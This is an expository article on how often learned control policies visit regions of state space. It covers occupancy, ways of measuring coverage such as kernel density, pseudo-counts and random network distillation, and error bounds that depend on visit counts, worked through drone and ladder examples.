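# Frequently visited, sparsely visited and unvisited regions of state space in learned control policies

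## States, policies, value estimates and visits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something (a robot arm, a warehouse's stock, a drone) from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. The program learns a control policy, which is a rule that assigns actions to situations. Engineers train and test such policies on recorded runs. Some situations occur thousands of times in these recordings, others occur once or twice, and a great many possible situations never occur. How far anyone can trust a learned policy in a given situation depends heavily on how often the recordings contain that situation or similar ones.

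### The control problem

The *state* of a system is a description of its situation at one moment, complete enough that knowing more about its past would not help to predict what happens next. For a drone that has to hover over a marked point, the state consists of three numbers each for position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation. Position alone is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the drone is hovering over the mark or crossing it at ten metres per second. The *state space* is the set of all states the system can be in.

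An *action* is what the controller does in one time step, here setting the four rotor thrusts. After each action the drone moves to a new state, which depends partly on random gusts, and the controller receives a *reward*, a number computed by a formula the designer chose. For hovering, the reward might be minus the distance to the mark, with a large deduction for a crash. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run. A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in every state $s$; a policy without randomness gives one action in each state probability 1. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, without the policy, make up a Markov decision process.

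A good policy collects a large total reward over the run. Most of the theory shrinks later rewards by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, giving the total $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and fifty time steps per second, a reward one second ahead counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run has no natural end. It also sets how far ahead rewards effectively count, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which for the drone is 100 steps or two seconds.

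The *value* of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected discounted total reward from that state onwards if the policy chooses every action. The value of a state-action pair, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and the policy chooses every action after it. These values are not known in advance, so a learning algorithm has to predict them, and each prediction is called a *value estimate*.

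Values at neighbouring moments constrain one another. The value of a state must equal the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads, averaged over the policy's choices and over chance. This is the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s') \Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

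One way to estimate the value of $s$ is to wait until runs end and average the totals that followed each visit to $s$. Another, based on the equation, is to take a single recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ and move the estimate for $s$ a little towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is itself an estimate. Learning one value estimate from others in this way is called *bootstrapping*. It needs no completed runs, and it lets trajectories that cross at a state share information about what came after. However, an error in the estimate for $s'$ passes back to $s$, and from there to every state that leads to $s$. A well-visited state can therefore inherit a bad value from a neighbour that rarely appears in the recordings.

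### Occupancy and raw counts

The simplest measure of visits is a tally of how many times state $s$ appears in the recordings. Theory mostly uses a different quantity, the discounted *occupancy* of a policy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, define it as

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

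The occupancy $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time step $t$, weighted by $\gamma^t$, summed over all time steps and multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values for all state-action pairs sum to one, so each value is the share of discounted time the policy spends on that pair. Summing over actions gives the occupancy of a state.

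A visit count describes one recording, so it grows with the number of runs and varies by chance. Occupancy is a property of the policy and the system together and does not depend on the recording. A recording only allows an estimate of it, which for continuous states requires some form of density estimation. Occupancy also gives less weight to later visits, while a count weights all visits equally. If every flight passes once through state A at take-off and once through state B ten seconds later, their counts are equal, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the occupancy of A is about 150 times that of B. A drone can therefore crash in a state that has almost no occupancy because it comes late in the run.

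Discounted occupancy, $d^\pi$, is used because it relates visits to value. A policy's expected discounted total reward equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average reward over state-action pairs, weighted by $d^\pi$. Kim and Oh (2026) give this identity in the preliminaries of *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The occupancy of each pair is therefore the weight its reward receives in the policy's overall value.

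Other definitions omit the discount. *Mapping Navigation Instructions to Continuous Control Actions with Position-Visitation Prediction* (2018) uses the time average over a run of fixed length $H$, $\frac{1}{H}\sum_t \Pr(s_t = s)$. *Explore-Go* (2024) uses the proportion of time that a policy spends in each state as the number of runs goes to infinity. These definitions are often more natural for short runs with a definite end.

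### Whose visits

The policy that produced a dataset can differ from the policy being evaluated. The *recording policy*, known in the literature as the behaviour policy or logging policy, is the one whose runs are in the dataset. The *target policy* is the one whose value or safety is in question. For example, a hospital might have ten years of its doctors' treatment records and want to know how well a newly computed treatment rule would have done. The doctors' habits are the recording policy, and the new rule is the target policy.

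Often nobody can write down the recording policy, because it was a changing mixture of people and software. Kim and Oh instead estimate its probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ as the share of recorded visits to $s$ in which $a$ was taken. This works when there are many visits to $s$, but the estimate means little when there are only two.

The distinction matters most in *offline* learning, where the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset. In *online* learning, the algorithm acts on the system while it learns, so it can collect more data on states where it has little. Jiang and Xie point out that online algorithms choose their own actions, including bad ones early on. Bad actions are harmless in a simulator but may do serious harm when patients or students are part of the environment. Offline learning avoids this danger by using logs of normal operation, but it depends on *coverage*,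 meaning how well the data include the states the target policy would reach and the actions it would take.

### Three regions

In an inventory-control problem in *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026), a recording policy that chose actions uniformly at random visited the entire state space. The learned values had the right shape but were about 0.1 too high throughout. In a second setting, the recording policy reached only one corner of the space. The estimates were accurate in that corner but unreliable where the policy could not reach.

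The other experiment, in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023), grouped states more finely, by ranges of visit count. A random policy played 100 runs of Deep Sea, a test problem on a 30-by-30 grid. The algorithm's uncertainty about its values generally fell as visits rose, and it was markedly larger for states with no visits than for all the others. This is a weaker finding than the inventory experiment's because it concerns the uncertainty the algorithm computed for itself, whereas the inventory experiment compared estimates with a benchmark solution.

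The state space can be divided into three regions by number of recorded visits. The *frequently visited region* contains the states with enough recorded visits to bound the error of a value estimate to a stated tolerance. The *sparsely visited region* contains the states with some recorded visits, but too few for that tolerance. The *unvisited region* contains the states with no recorded visits.

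These labels depend on more than the state itself. They depend on the dataset, because more runs, or runs by another policy, move the boundaries. They depend on the tolerance, because a visit count just large enough to estimate a value to within 0.1 is too small to estimate it to within 0.01. They also depend on how states are grouped, which is easy to overlook.

A drone's state consists of twelve continuous numbers, and an exact combination practically never recurs, so counting visits requires grouping states into cells. Dividing the range of each number into ten intervals gives $10^{12}$ cells. An hour of flight at fifty recorded states per second yields 180,000 states, which can reach fewer than two cells in every ten million. Dividing each range in half instead gives 4,096 cells, with an average of 44 visits each. However, the coarser grid groups together states whose true values may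 be far apart, so a high count in one of its cells is weaker evidence than it looks. *Mapping Navigation Instructions to Continuous Control Actions with Position-Visitation Prediction* makes the grouping explicit with a function that maps every full state to an element of a smaller discrete space, and predicts visits there.

Some unvisited states are unreachable, while others are reachable but the recording policy has not visited them yet. A state is *reachable* if some sequence of allowed actions leads to it with positive probability from the start states. A drone in a sealed hall, for example, cannot reach a point outside the walls. *Explore-Go* makes this distinction between test tasks for a trained policy. One task begins in a different start state that the policy could have reached from the training task, while another has a different background, which no action in training could have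 produced.

Unreachable states and reachable but unvisited states both have a visit count of zero, so the data alone cannot distinguish them. The difference matters greatly for safety. An unreachable state can do no harm as long as the system and its starting conditions don't change, but a new policy may enter a reachable one on its first day of use. Any certificate, meaning a proof or statistical guarantee that a policy meets a stated property, must therefore account for the reachable states that the data doesn't cover.

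### A ladder with sixteen rungs

A small invented example illustrates the regions. A climber starts on rung 0 of a ladder whose rungs are numbered 0 to 15. Each rung $k$ from 0 to 14 has two actions. "Climb" leads to the next rung up and earns nothing. "Let go" ends the run with a prize of 1 with probability $p_k$, and 0 otherwise. Reaching rung 15 also ends the run, with a prize of 1 with probability $p_{15}$, and 0 otherwise. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

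At every rung, the recording policy climbs with probability 0.3 and lets go with probability 0.7. The dataset contains 10,000 runs. To reach rung $k$, a run must climb $k$ times in a row, which happens with probability $0.3^k$. The expected number of visits to rung $k$ is therefore $10{,}000 \times 0.3^k$.

| Rung | Expected visits in 10,000 runs | Chance that no run gets there | Provisional region |
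|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | frequently visited |
| 1 | 3,000 | practically 0 | frequently visited |
| 2 | 900 | practically 0 | frequently visited |
| 3 | 270 | practically 0 | frequently visited |
| 4 | 81 | practically 0 | sparsely visited |
| 5 | 24 | practically 0 | sparsely visited |
| 6 | 7 | 0.07% | sparsely visited |
| 7 | 2 | 11% | sparsely visited |
| 8 | 0.7 | 52% | unvisited |
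| 9 | 0.2 | 82% | unvisited |
| 10 | 0.06 | 94% | unvisited |
| 15 | 0.00014 | 99.99% | unvisited |

The labels depend on two assumptions. The first is a cut-off of 100 visits between "frequently" and "sparsely" visited states, a provisional round number to be used until an error bound gives the number of visits needed for a chosen tolerance. The second is that the highest rung in the dataset is rung 7. The highest rung varies by chance, but rung 7 is the most likely, with a probability of about 41 per cent, followed by rung 8 at about 30 per cent.

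The discounted formula for occupancy can't be used here because $1-\gamma$ is zero, but the undiscounted version can. A run visits $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ rungs on average, so the recording policy spends $0.7 \times 0.3^k$ of its time on rung $k$, or 70 per cent on rung 0 and just under 2 per cent on rung 3.

For rungs 0 to 14, the Bellman equation reduces to $V(k) = 0.7\,p_k + 0.3\,V(k+1)$. The recordings give direct evidence about $p_k$ at every rung where a run let go. Every recorded visit to rung 7 ended in letting go, since the dataset would otherwise contain rung 8. The observed frequency of climbing from rung 7 is therefore zero, although the true probability is 0.3. A state can thus be visited even though one of its actions has never been tried. A bootstrapped estimate for climbing from rung 7 would depend on the value of rung 8, for which there are no data.

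Rungs 8 to 15 are all reachable and are unvisited only because of how the recording policy behaves. Collecting more runs with the same policy is a slow remedy, since one expected visit to rung 15 takes about 70 million runs. A recording policy that climbed with probability 0.9 would reach rung 15 about 2,000 times in the same 10,000 runs.

Now suppose the target policy always climbs. It passes through every rung and finishes on rung 15 each time, so its value is $p_{15}$. The 10,000 recorded runs contain thousands of prizes, but none came from rung 15.

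## Measuring how often each region was visited

When there are few states, a table of counts is enough to identify the regions. A program reads through the recordings and adds one to $N(s)$ at every visit to state $s$ and one to $N(s,a)$ whenever the recording policy takes action $a$ there. It then compares the totals with a cut-off, as in the table for the ladder.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) points out that exact visit counts are of little use outside small problems because states rarely recur. The alternatives all count visits to similar states as well, and they differ mainly in how they define similarity.

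### Bins

The simplest substitute is a grid of cells like the drone's, but the cells quickly outnumber the records as coordinates are added. Wider cells hold more records but soon become too coarse. Suppose the records are spread evenly over the ranges of $m$ coordinates and each cell has to hold one per cent of them. Each cell must then span $0.01^{1/m}$ of each range, which is 10 per cent for two coordinates but 68 per cent for twelve. A cell that wide groups a level drone with a steeply tilted one. Real records cluster, so cells in the clusters hold more records than this even spread would give them, and cells elsewhere hold fewer.

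Researchers therefore often bin only a few coordinates. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage for Cheetah, a simulated running robot whose state has 17 coordinates. Coverage was the fraction of bins visited at least once, and the bins covered only two velocities. Two very different postures with the same two velocities therefore counted as one state.

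*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another option, which is to convert each state into a short code and count how often each code occurs. States with the same code form one bin, so the count is only meaningful if the coding function gives the same code to states that behave alike.

### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation has no cells. It places a small bump of probability on every recorded state and adds the bumps together. The inputs are $n$ recorded states $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with $m$ coordinates each, and a bandwidth $h$ that sets the width of the bumps. The output is an estimated density at any state $x$:

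$$\hat d(x) = \frac{1}{n h^m} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right), \qquad K(u) = (2\pi)^{-m/2} e^{-\|u\|^2/2}$$

The number of visits to a small region around $x$ is approximately $n\hat d(x)$ times the region's volume, and this number can be compared with a cut-off.

A very small bandwidth produces a spike at each record and almost nothing in between, while a very large one smears all the records into one lump. A common default is Silverman's rule. For coordinates rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, it sets

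$$h = \left(\frac{4}{(m+2)\,n}\right)^{1/(m+4)}$$

With 30,000 records, this gives a bandwidth of 0.26 standard deviations for four coordinates and 0.57 for seventeen. With seventeen coordinates, a hundred times as much data would reduce the bandwidth only to 0.46.

The bandwidth rule suits normally distributed data. If the records form several clusters, the bandwidth is too wide and the estimate assigns too much density to the gaps between them. The Gaussian bumps also extend through obstacles, so a drone that often flies close to a wall produces a positive density on the far side of it. Because a Gaussian bump never falls to zero, the estimate is positive everywhere, and someone has to choose a cut-off below which states count as unvisited.

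### Distance to the nearest recorded states

A nearest-neighbour measure gives the distance $r_k$ from a state to its $k$-th closest stored record, for a chosen $k$. A large distance means the state is unfamiliar. If a density is needed, it can be estimated as $k/(n\,c_m\,r_k^m)$, where $n$ is the number of records and $c_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions. This method needs no bandwidth, because the neighbourhood widens automatically where records are sparse. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) lists a test of this kind, called "novelty coverage", which checks whether a new sample is far enough from the existing ones.

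With $k = 1$, a single stray record makes all nearby states look frequently visited. A larger $k$ prevents this but blurs small regions. Distances also become less informative as the number of coordinates grows. For independent, normally distributed coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two random states in two dimensions averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In seventeen dimensions, it averages 5.7, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Most pairs of states are then about equally far apart, so a threshold on distance separates them poorly.

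### Pseudo-counts

A pseudo-count converts the output of a density model back into a number of visits. The density model can be any model that assigns a probability to each state and learns from examples, including one for camera images. Let $\rho_n(x)$ be the probability it assigns to $x$ after $n$ records, and $\rho'_n(x)$ the probability after training on $x$ once more. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* introduced two unknowns, the pseudo-count $\hat N$ and a pseudo-total $\hat n$, and required one extra observation to raise both by one:

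$$\rho_n(x) = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho'_n(x) = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

The first equation gives $\hat n = \hat N/\rho_n(x)$. Substituting this into the second and solving for $\hat N$ gives

$$\hat N(x) = \frac{\rho_n(x)\,\big(1 - \rho'_n(x)\big)}{\rho'_n(x) - \rho_n(x)}$$

The pseudo-count is high when one more example of $x$ hardly changes the model's probability for $x$, and low when the probability jumps. The formula only works if training on $x$ never lowers the probability of $x$. When the model's probabilities are the observed frequencies, the formula returns the true count, as *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) notes. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) uses a shorter approximation, $1/(\rho'_n/\rho_n - 1)$, which is close when the probabilities are small. *Count-Based Exploration with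 Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that pseudo-counts grow roughly in proportion to real counts, but only under certain assumptions about the model.

In the ladder example, a model that generalises too broadly can give high pseudo-counts to rungs that no run reached. One such model assumes that every rung receives the same fixed fraction of the visits to the rung below, and estimates that fraction from all the data. The 10,000 runs contain about 14,300 rung visits, and the estimated fraction is 0.3. A first visit to rung 8 would raise the fraction to only 0.30026, and the probability of rung 8 by 0.66 per cent. The pseudo-count of rung 8 is therefore about 152, so a cut-off of 100 would classify it as frequently visited. Rung 15 gets a pseudo-count of about 41.

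These numbers measure how tightly the data constrain the model's one parameter. They would be good evidence about rung 8 if the fixed-fraction assumption were true, but the recordings cannot confirm that assumption above rung 7, and it concerns visits, not prizes. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) includes a simpler version that multiplies the number of records by the model's probability, which gives 0.66 for rung 8. The paper found that the full formula usually gave larger values and guided exploration better, but here the simpler version is much closer to the truth.

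### Random network distillation

Random network distillation uses prediction error as a sign of novelty and needs no density model. A first neural network, the target, has random weights that never change, and it converts each state into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, trains on the recorded states to reproduce those numbers. For any state $s$, the output is the squared error

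$$e(s) = \big\|\hat f(s) - f(s)\big\|^2$$

where $f$ is the target and $\hat f$ the predictor. The error should be small for states like those in the training data and large elsewhere.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each training set had the same total number of images but a different proportion of zeros to one other digit. The error on unseen images of that other digit fell as its number of training examples rose. *Exploring Unknown States with Action Balance* (2020) therefore uses the error as a stand-in for how often an input occurred. Because the error has no natural unit, converting it into a number of visits requires calibrating it on states whose counts are known.

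A good enough predictor could match the target on every input, visited or not, and the error would then not show which inputs had been visited. The 2018 paper raises this objection itself. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) found that, in practice, the signal does fade as the predictor keeps training, and that the method detects large changes of state but barely detects small ones. How well the method works also depends on the choice of random starting weights.

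Diaz-Bone and colleagues found a related weakness in a one-dimensional regression test. Standard random networks were close to straight lines over the range of the data. A second network trained to cancel such a line at a few clusters of data also cancelled it in the gaps between them, so the estimated uncertainty there fell sharply even though the predictions were inaccurate. They note that random network distillation measures the same kind of leftover error. A low error in a gap between two well-visited regions is therefore weak evidence that the gap was visited.

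Researchers have also disagreed about whether random network distillation can recognise unfamiliar actions. Rezaeifar and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it could not distinguish recorded actions from altered ones well enough. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) repeated the comparison with random actions and with recorded actions plus varying amounts of noise. In that test, the method separated these from the original recorded actions about as well as a trained ensemble of value networks did. The conflicting results suggest that small implementation choices matter a great deal, so the test is worth repeating on each new dataset.

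### Classifiers that estimate a ratio

For judging a target policy, the absolute density of a state is often less useful than a ratio: how much more often the target policy visits the state than the recordings do. A classifier can estimate this ratio without estimating either density. Take samples from two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, and train a classifier $f$ to output the probability that a sample came from $P$. Giving both sets equal weight, training maximises

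$$\sum_x \Big[\, P(x)\,\log f(x) + Q(x)\,\log\big(1 - f(x)\big) \Big]$$

At each $x$, the maximum lies where $P(x)/f(x) = Q(x)/(1-f(x))$. The best classifier is thus $f(x) = P(x)/(P(x)+Q(x))$, and $f(x)/(1-f(x))$ equals the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$.

On the ladder, the policy that always climbs spends one sixteenth of its time on each rung. The ratio of this share to the recording policy's share is 0.09 on rung 0, 3.3 on rung 3 and about 400 on rung 7. The dataset has no records on rung 8, so the observed ratio there is infinite. Estimating these ratios also requires running the target policy to collect samples, at least in a simulator.

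Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, use a classifier to compare state-action pairs from successful and failed robot runs, and reward the robot for resembling the successes. The score is the logarithm of how often a pair appears in successes relative to failures, limited to a fixed range so that extreme values cannot dominate. Their count-based definition gives a pair absent from both sets the lowest possible score, the same as a pair seen only in failures. This is cautious for a reward, but it means the score cannot distinguish unvisited pairs from those seen only in failures. A trained classifier doesn't follow this convention, because where neither set has samples it extrapolates and its output can take any value.

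### Where studies draw the lines

None of these measures determines where the boundaries between frequently visited, sparsely visited and unvisited regions lie. Visit-count thresholds that come with guarantees are derived from error bounds, but experimental papers mostly use relative cut-offs. The comparison by Diaz-Bone and colleagues is a useful example because they also check the labels against actual value errors.

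They froze a partly trained policy for each of two simulated tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and running with Cheetah. They fitted a Gaussian kernel density to 30,000 states the policy had visited, using rescaled coordinates and Silverman's rule. For each task, they then chose six configurations, from common to very unusual, and tested 20 values of one velocity in each. They ranked these test states by density, labelled the top third familiar and the bottom third unfamiliar, and left out the middle third. The labels are relative, so a state can be labelled unfamiliar even if the policy has visited it.

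They ran the frozen policy 16 times from every test state and averaged the discounted rewards to obtain true values. They compared two ways of training a value network that also outputs an estimate of its uncertainty. Both add fixed random functions to the value estimate and train the network to cancel them on visited states, so that the remaining spread indicates unfamiliarity. Ordinary bootstrapped training fits the rewards and the cancellation together, while the new method, temporal uncertainty difference learning, fits them separately.

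With ordinary training on the pole task, the uncertainty was nearly the same in familiar and unfamiliar states, and the predicted values were slightly too high. With separate training, the uncertainty was low where the density was high and stayed high where the density was low. The uncertainty also correlated better with the true value error, and the predicted values closely followed the measured values overall. On Cheetah, both improvements appeared only when the random functions were smooth enough. Both methods still predicted values poorly in parts of the low-density region. These results, from two simulated tasks with three training runs each, support treating low density as a warning of value error, but they don't establish the density at which the error becomes acceptable.

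In the same paper's tests on eight standard regression datasets, the method that best recognised unfamiliar inputs was worse than an ordinary ensemble of networks at predicting the size of errors. Recognition was scored as the probability that a badly predicted unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The method scored 0.844 and the ensemble 0.734. But the method's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.176 with the size of the error, compared with 0.304 for the ensemble.

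### Coverage of a whole dataset

Some measures summarise an entire dataset in one number. Schweighofer, Radler and colleagues (2022), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define state-action coverage as the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. Their reference contains everything a policy did during training, which they assume to be the most varied data available. The ratio can exceed 1 if that assumption fails. For large datasets, they estimate the number of distinct pairs with HyperLogLog, an algorithm that doesn't need to store them all.

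In one study, researchers built 150 datasets from six deterministic environments and trained 6,750 policies on them with nine algorithms. Deep Q-networks and their variants, which learn values without restricting the policy, needed high coverage to find a good policy. The performance of behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, depended instead on how much reward the recorded runs had earned. Algorithms that keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour performed well if either coverage or recorded reward was high, or if both were moderate.

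Counting distinct pairs does not distinguish sparsely visited regions from frequently visited ones, because a pair seen once counts as much as a pair seen ten thousand times. The count also does not show which pairs are missing. On the ladder, the runs cover climbing on rungs 0 to 6 and letting go on rungs 0 to 7, which is 15 of the 30 possible pairs, but the dataset contains nothing about the rung where the always-climbing policy gets its reward.

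Lei, Cheng and Tao (2025), in *State Diversity Matters in Offline Behavior Distillation*, found that the benefit of varied data also depends on how well the policy fits it. They compared a varied dataset from weaker policies with a narrower one from better policies. On Halfcheetah, a simulated runner, policies trained on the full datasets scored 45.1 with the varied data and 53.1 with the narrower data. They then condensed each dataset into a few hundred artificial examples, which leaves the policy with a much larger fitting error. The varied data now did better, scoring 35.9 against 22.0. They argue that a policy that makes more mistakes leaves the expert's usual states more often, so it needs to have learned how to return.

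They also estimated the density of each state with a normalising flow, a neural network that transforms the data step by step into a simple known distribution. Giving rare states slightly more weight during condensing raised the average score from 35.3 to 38.8.

Kusari's approximate pseudo-coverage is designed for continuous states. After every batch of training episodes, it projects the visited states onto a plane with t-SNE, which tends to keep neighbouring points together. It then lays a grid over the plane and calculates the share of cells that contain a point. In 50 runs of a pole-balancing task, a method that chose start states to fill gaps raised this measure by 19.5 per cent and the reward per episode by 42.3 per cent. Better coverage may not have caused the higher reward, because the method also restarted episodes near start states that had scored well.

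The measure has two deeper problems. The grid extends only as far as the visited states, so the measure leaves out any unvisited region beyond them, even a large one. t-SNE also computes a new layout for each batch and can place the same state in a different cell each time, so adding up cells across batches is unreliable.

### What a density map leaves out

Every density or distance depends on how engineers describe the state. Recording the drone's position in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its weight relative to tilt by a thousand. Rescaling each coordinate removes the effect of units but gives a trivial coordinate, such as cabin temperature, the same weight as tilt. Angles of 1 and 359 degrees look far apart unless the description treats angles as circular. If engineers use learned or hand-chosen features, two states with identical features get identical counts, even if the drone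 is safe in one and about to crash in the other.

Records from one trajectory are also not independent. A drone that hovers for ten seconds produces 500 nearly identical records, but a density estimate counts them as 500 independent ones. If the correlation between successive records is $c$ and decays geometrically with the number of steps between records, $n$ records carry about as much information about an average as $n(1-c)/(1+c)$ independent ones. With $c = 0.98$, the 500 records are equivalent to about five independent ones. Silverman's rule also assumes independence, so it gives too narrow a bandwidth. A simple safeguard is to count the separate runs that pass through a region. On the ladder, this count equals the number of records because no run visits a rung twice.

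Counting visits to states alone also doesn't show which actions were never tried, such as climbing from rung 7. Even a frequently visited state can have untried actions. If the recording policy always let go on rung 3, that rung would still have 270 visits but no attempts to climb. Counting state-action pairs shows which actions are missing. For the drone, this means adding four rotor thrusts to the twelve state coordinates, so a cell has to span 75 per cent of each coordinate's range, instead of 68, to hold one per cent of evenly spread records.

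## When many visits make a value estimate reliable

A visit count matters because the error of an average shrinks as observations accumulate. Call the total reward that follows a visit its *return*, and suppose $n$ independent returns, each between 0 and 1, have the average $\bar G$ and the true mean $V$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the two. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

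$$|\bar G - V| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

For 95 per cent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the right-hand side equals $1.36/\sqrt{n}$. On the ladder, the return after a visit is the prize at the end of the run. The runs are independent and no run visits a rung twice, so the returns at any one rung are independent.

| Rung | Expected visits | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.014 |
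| 1 | 3,000 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 270 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.51 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many visits. With seven visits and an average near 0.5, the interval covers every possible value from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives wide intervals because it uses only the range of the returns. An exact binomial calculation gives a narrower interval, but with three prizes in seven visits it still runs from 0.10 to 0.82.

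The inequality covers one average at a time. Dividing $\delta$ by eight makes it hold for all eight visited rungs at once, but widens each interval by 25 per cent. Covering a million averages would widen them by a factor of only 2.2. This slow, logarithmic growth matters later, when a learning algorithm chooses among many candidate functions.

These averages estimate the value of the recording policy, not that of always climbing. A standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each run's return by the probability that the target policy would choose that run's actions, divided by the probability that the recording policy would. Jiang and Xie point out that this ratio is a product over the steps of the run, so the possible weights can grow exponentially with the run's length. In their example, a system has one state and two actions, the recording policy chooses at random, and the target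 policy always takes the same action. Over 20 steps, only about one run in a million matches the target policy, although half of all recorded steps contain the target policy's action. Methods that learn a value for each state-action pair can use all of those steps.

### How Bellman errors add up

Let $\hat Q$ be a value estimate for the target policy $\pi$. Its *Bellman error* at a state-action pair is the gap between the estimate and the reward plus the estimated value of what follows:

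$$b(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - r(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the target policy's action there. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's true expected return from the start states and $\hat J(\pi)$ the return that $\hat Q$ predicts. The telescoping identity relates the two:

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, b(s,a)$$

This follows from adding up the Bellman errors along one run of the target policy, with the error at step $t$ discounted by $\gamma^t$. On average, step $t$ subtracts $\gamma^{t+1}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$ and step $t+1$ adds it back. This leaves the first estimate minus the discounted rewards, which is $\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)$ on average. The discounted frequency of each state-action pair in this sum is its occupancy divided by $1-\gamma$.

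The identity is exact, and it weights Bellman errors by the target policy's occupancy. An error at a state-action pair the target policy never visits therefore has no effect on the predicted return. Positive and negative errors can cancel, but small errors with the same sign accumulate. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an average Bellman error of 0.01 shifts the predicted return by 1.

The ladder has no discounting, so the Bellman errors add up over the run. Suppose an algorithm estimates the value of always climbing as 0.5 on every rung. Climbing gives no reward and leads to a rung with the same estimate, so the Bellman error is zero on rungs 0 to 14. The whole error, $0.5 - p_{15}$, comes from rung 15. An estimate of 0.1 or 0.9 on every rung would fit the recorded climbs equally well.

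### The concentrability coefficient

An algorithm can measure Bellman errors only on its records, but the identity uses their average over the target policy's occupancy. The *concentrability coefficient* $C$, which connects the two, is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the target policy's occupancy to how often the data source produces that pair.

The argument has four steps. The error in the predicted return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average size of the Bellman error under the target policy, since ignoring signs can only increase the total. That average is at most the root mean square error under the same policy. No pair is more than $C$ times as common under the target policy as in the data, so moving to the data's frequencies multiplies the mean square by at most $C$, and its root by at most $\sqrt{C}$. Finally, a statistical bound much like Hoeffding's limits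 the root mean square error on the data. Together, the steps give

$$\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate value functions, $n$ is the number of independent recorded steps, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. In effect, poor coverage divides the size of the dataset by $C$.

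Per run, the always-climbing policy visits rung $k$ of the ladder $1/0.3^k$ times as often as the recording policy. This is 37 times as often on rung 3, about 170,000 times on rung 10 and 70 million times on rung 15. The always-climbing policy makes 16 visits per run and the recording policy averages 1.43, so the ratio of their shares of time on rung 15 is about eleven times smaller than the ratio of visits, which gives $C \approx 6.2$ million. The dataset holds about 14,300 visits, so $\sqrt{C/n}$ alone is about 21, for a value that must lie between 0 and 1. If the recording policy climbed with probability 0.9, $C$ would be about 2.5.

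The coefficient $C$ describes the source of the data, not one particular dataset. It is finite here because the recording policy would reach rung 15 given enough runs. If that policy never climbed past rung 7, $C$ would be infinite, and more runs wouldn't help.

The bound also assumes a single target policy fixed in advance. An algorithm that searches for the best of many policies may pick one whose value it overestimates, so the simplest guarantees require good coverage of every candidate. This can be impossible, as in Jiang and Xie's example of a branching tree where every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has over a million paths, and any dataset gives at least one of them a coefficient of a million or more. Pessimistic methods, which lower value estimates where records are few, need good coverage only of the policy whose performance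 they must match.

### Coverage without visits to every state

The coefficient $C$ compares frequencies one pair at a time, so it does not account for what the data on one pair imply about another. If the candidate functions have a simple form, errors on recorded pairs also limit errors on other pairs. Jiang and Xie therefore replace the ratio of frequencies with a ratio of mean squared Bellman errors. They divide each candidate's error under the target policy by its error under the data and take the largest ratio across candidates.

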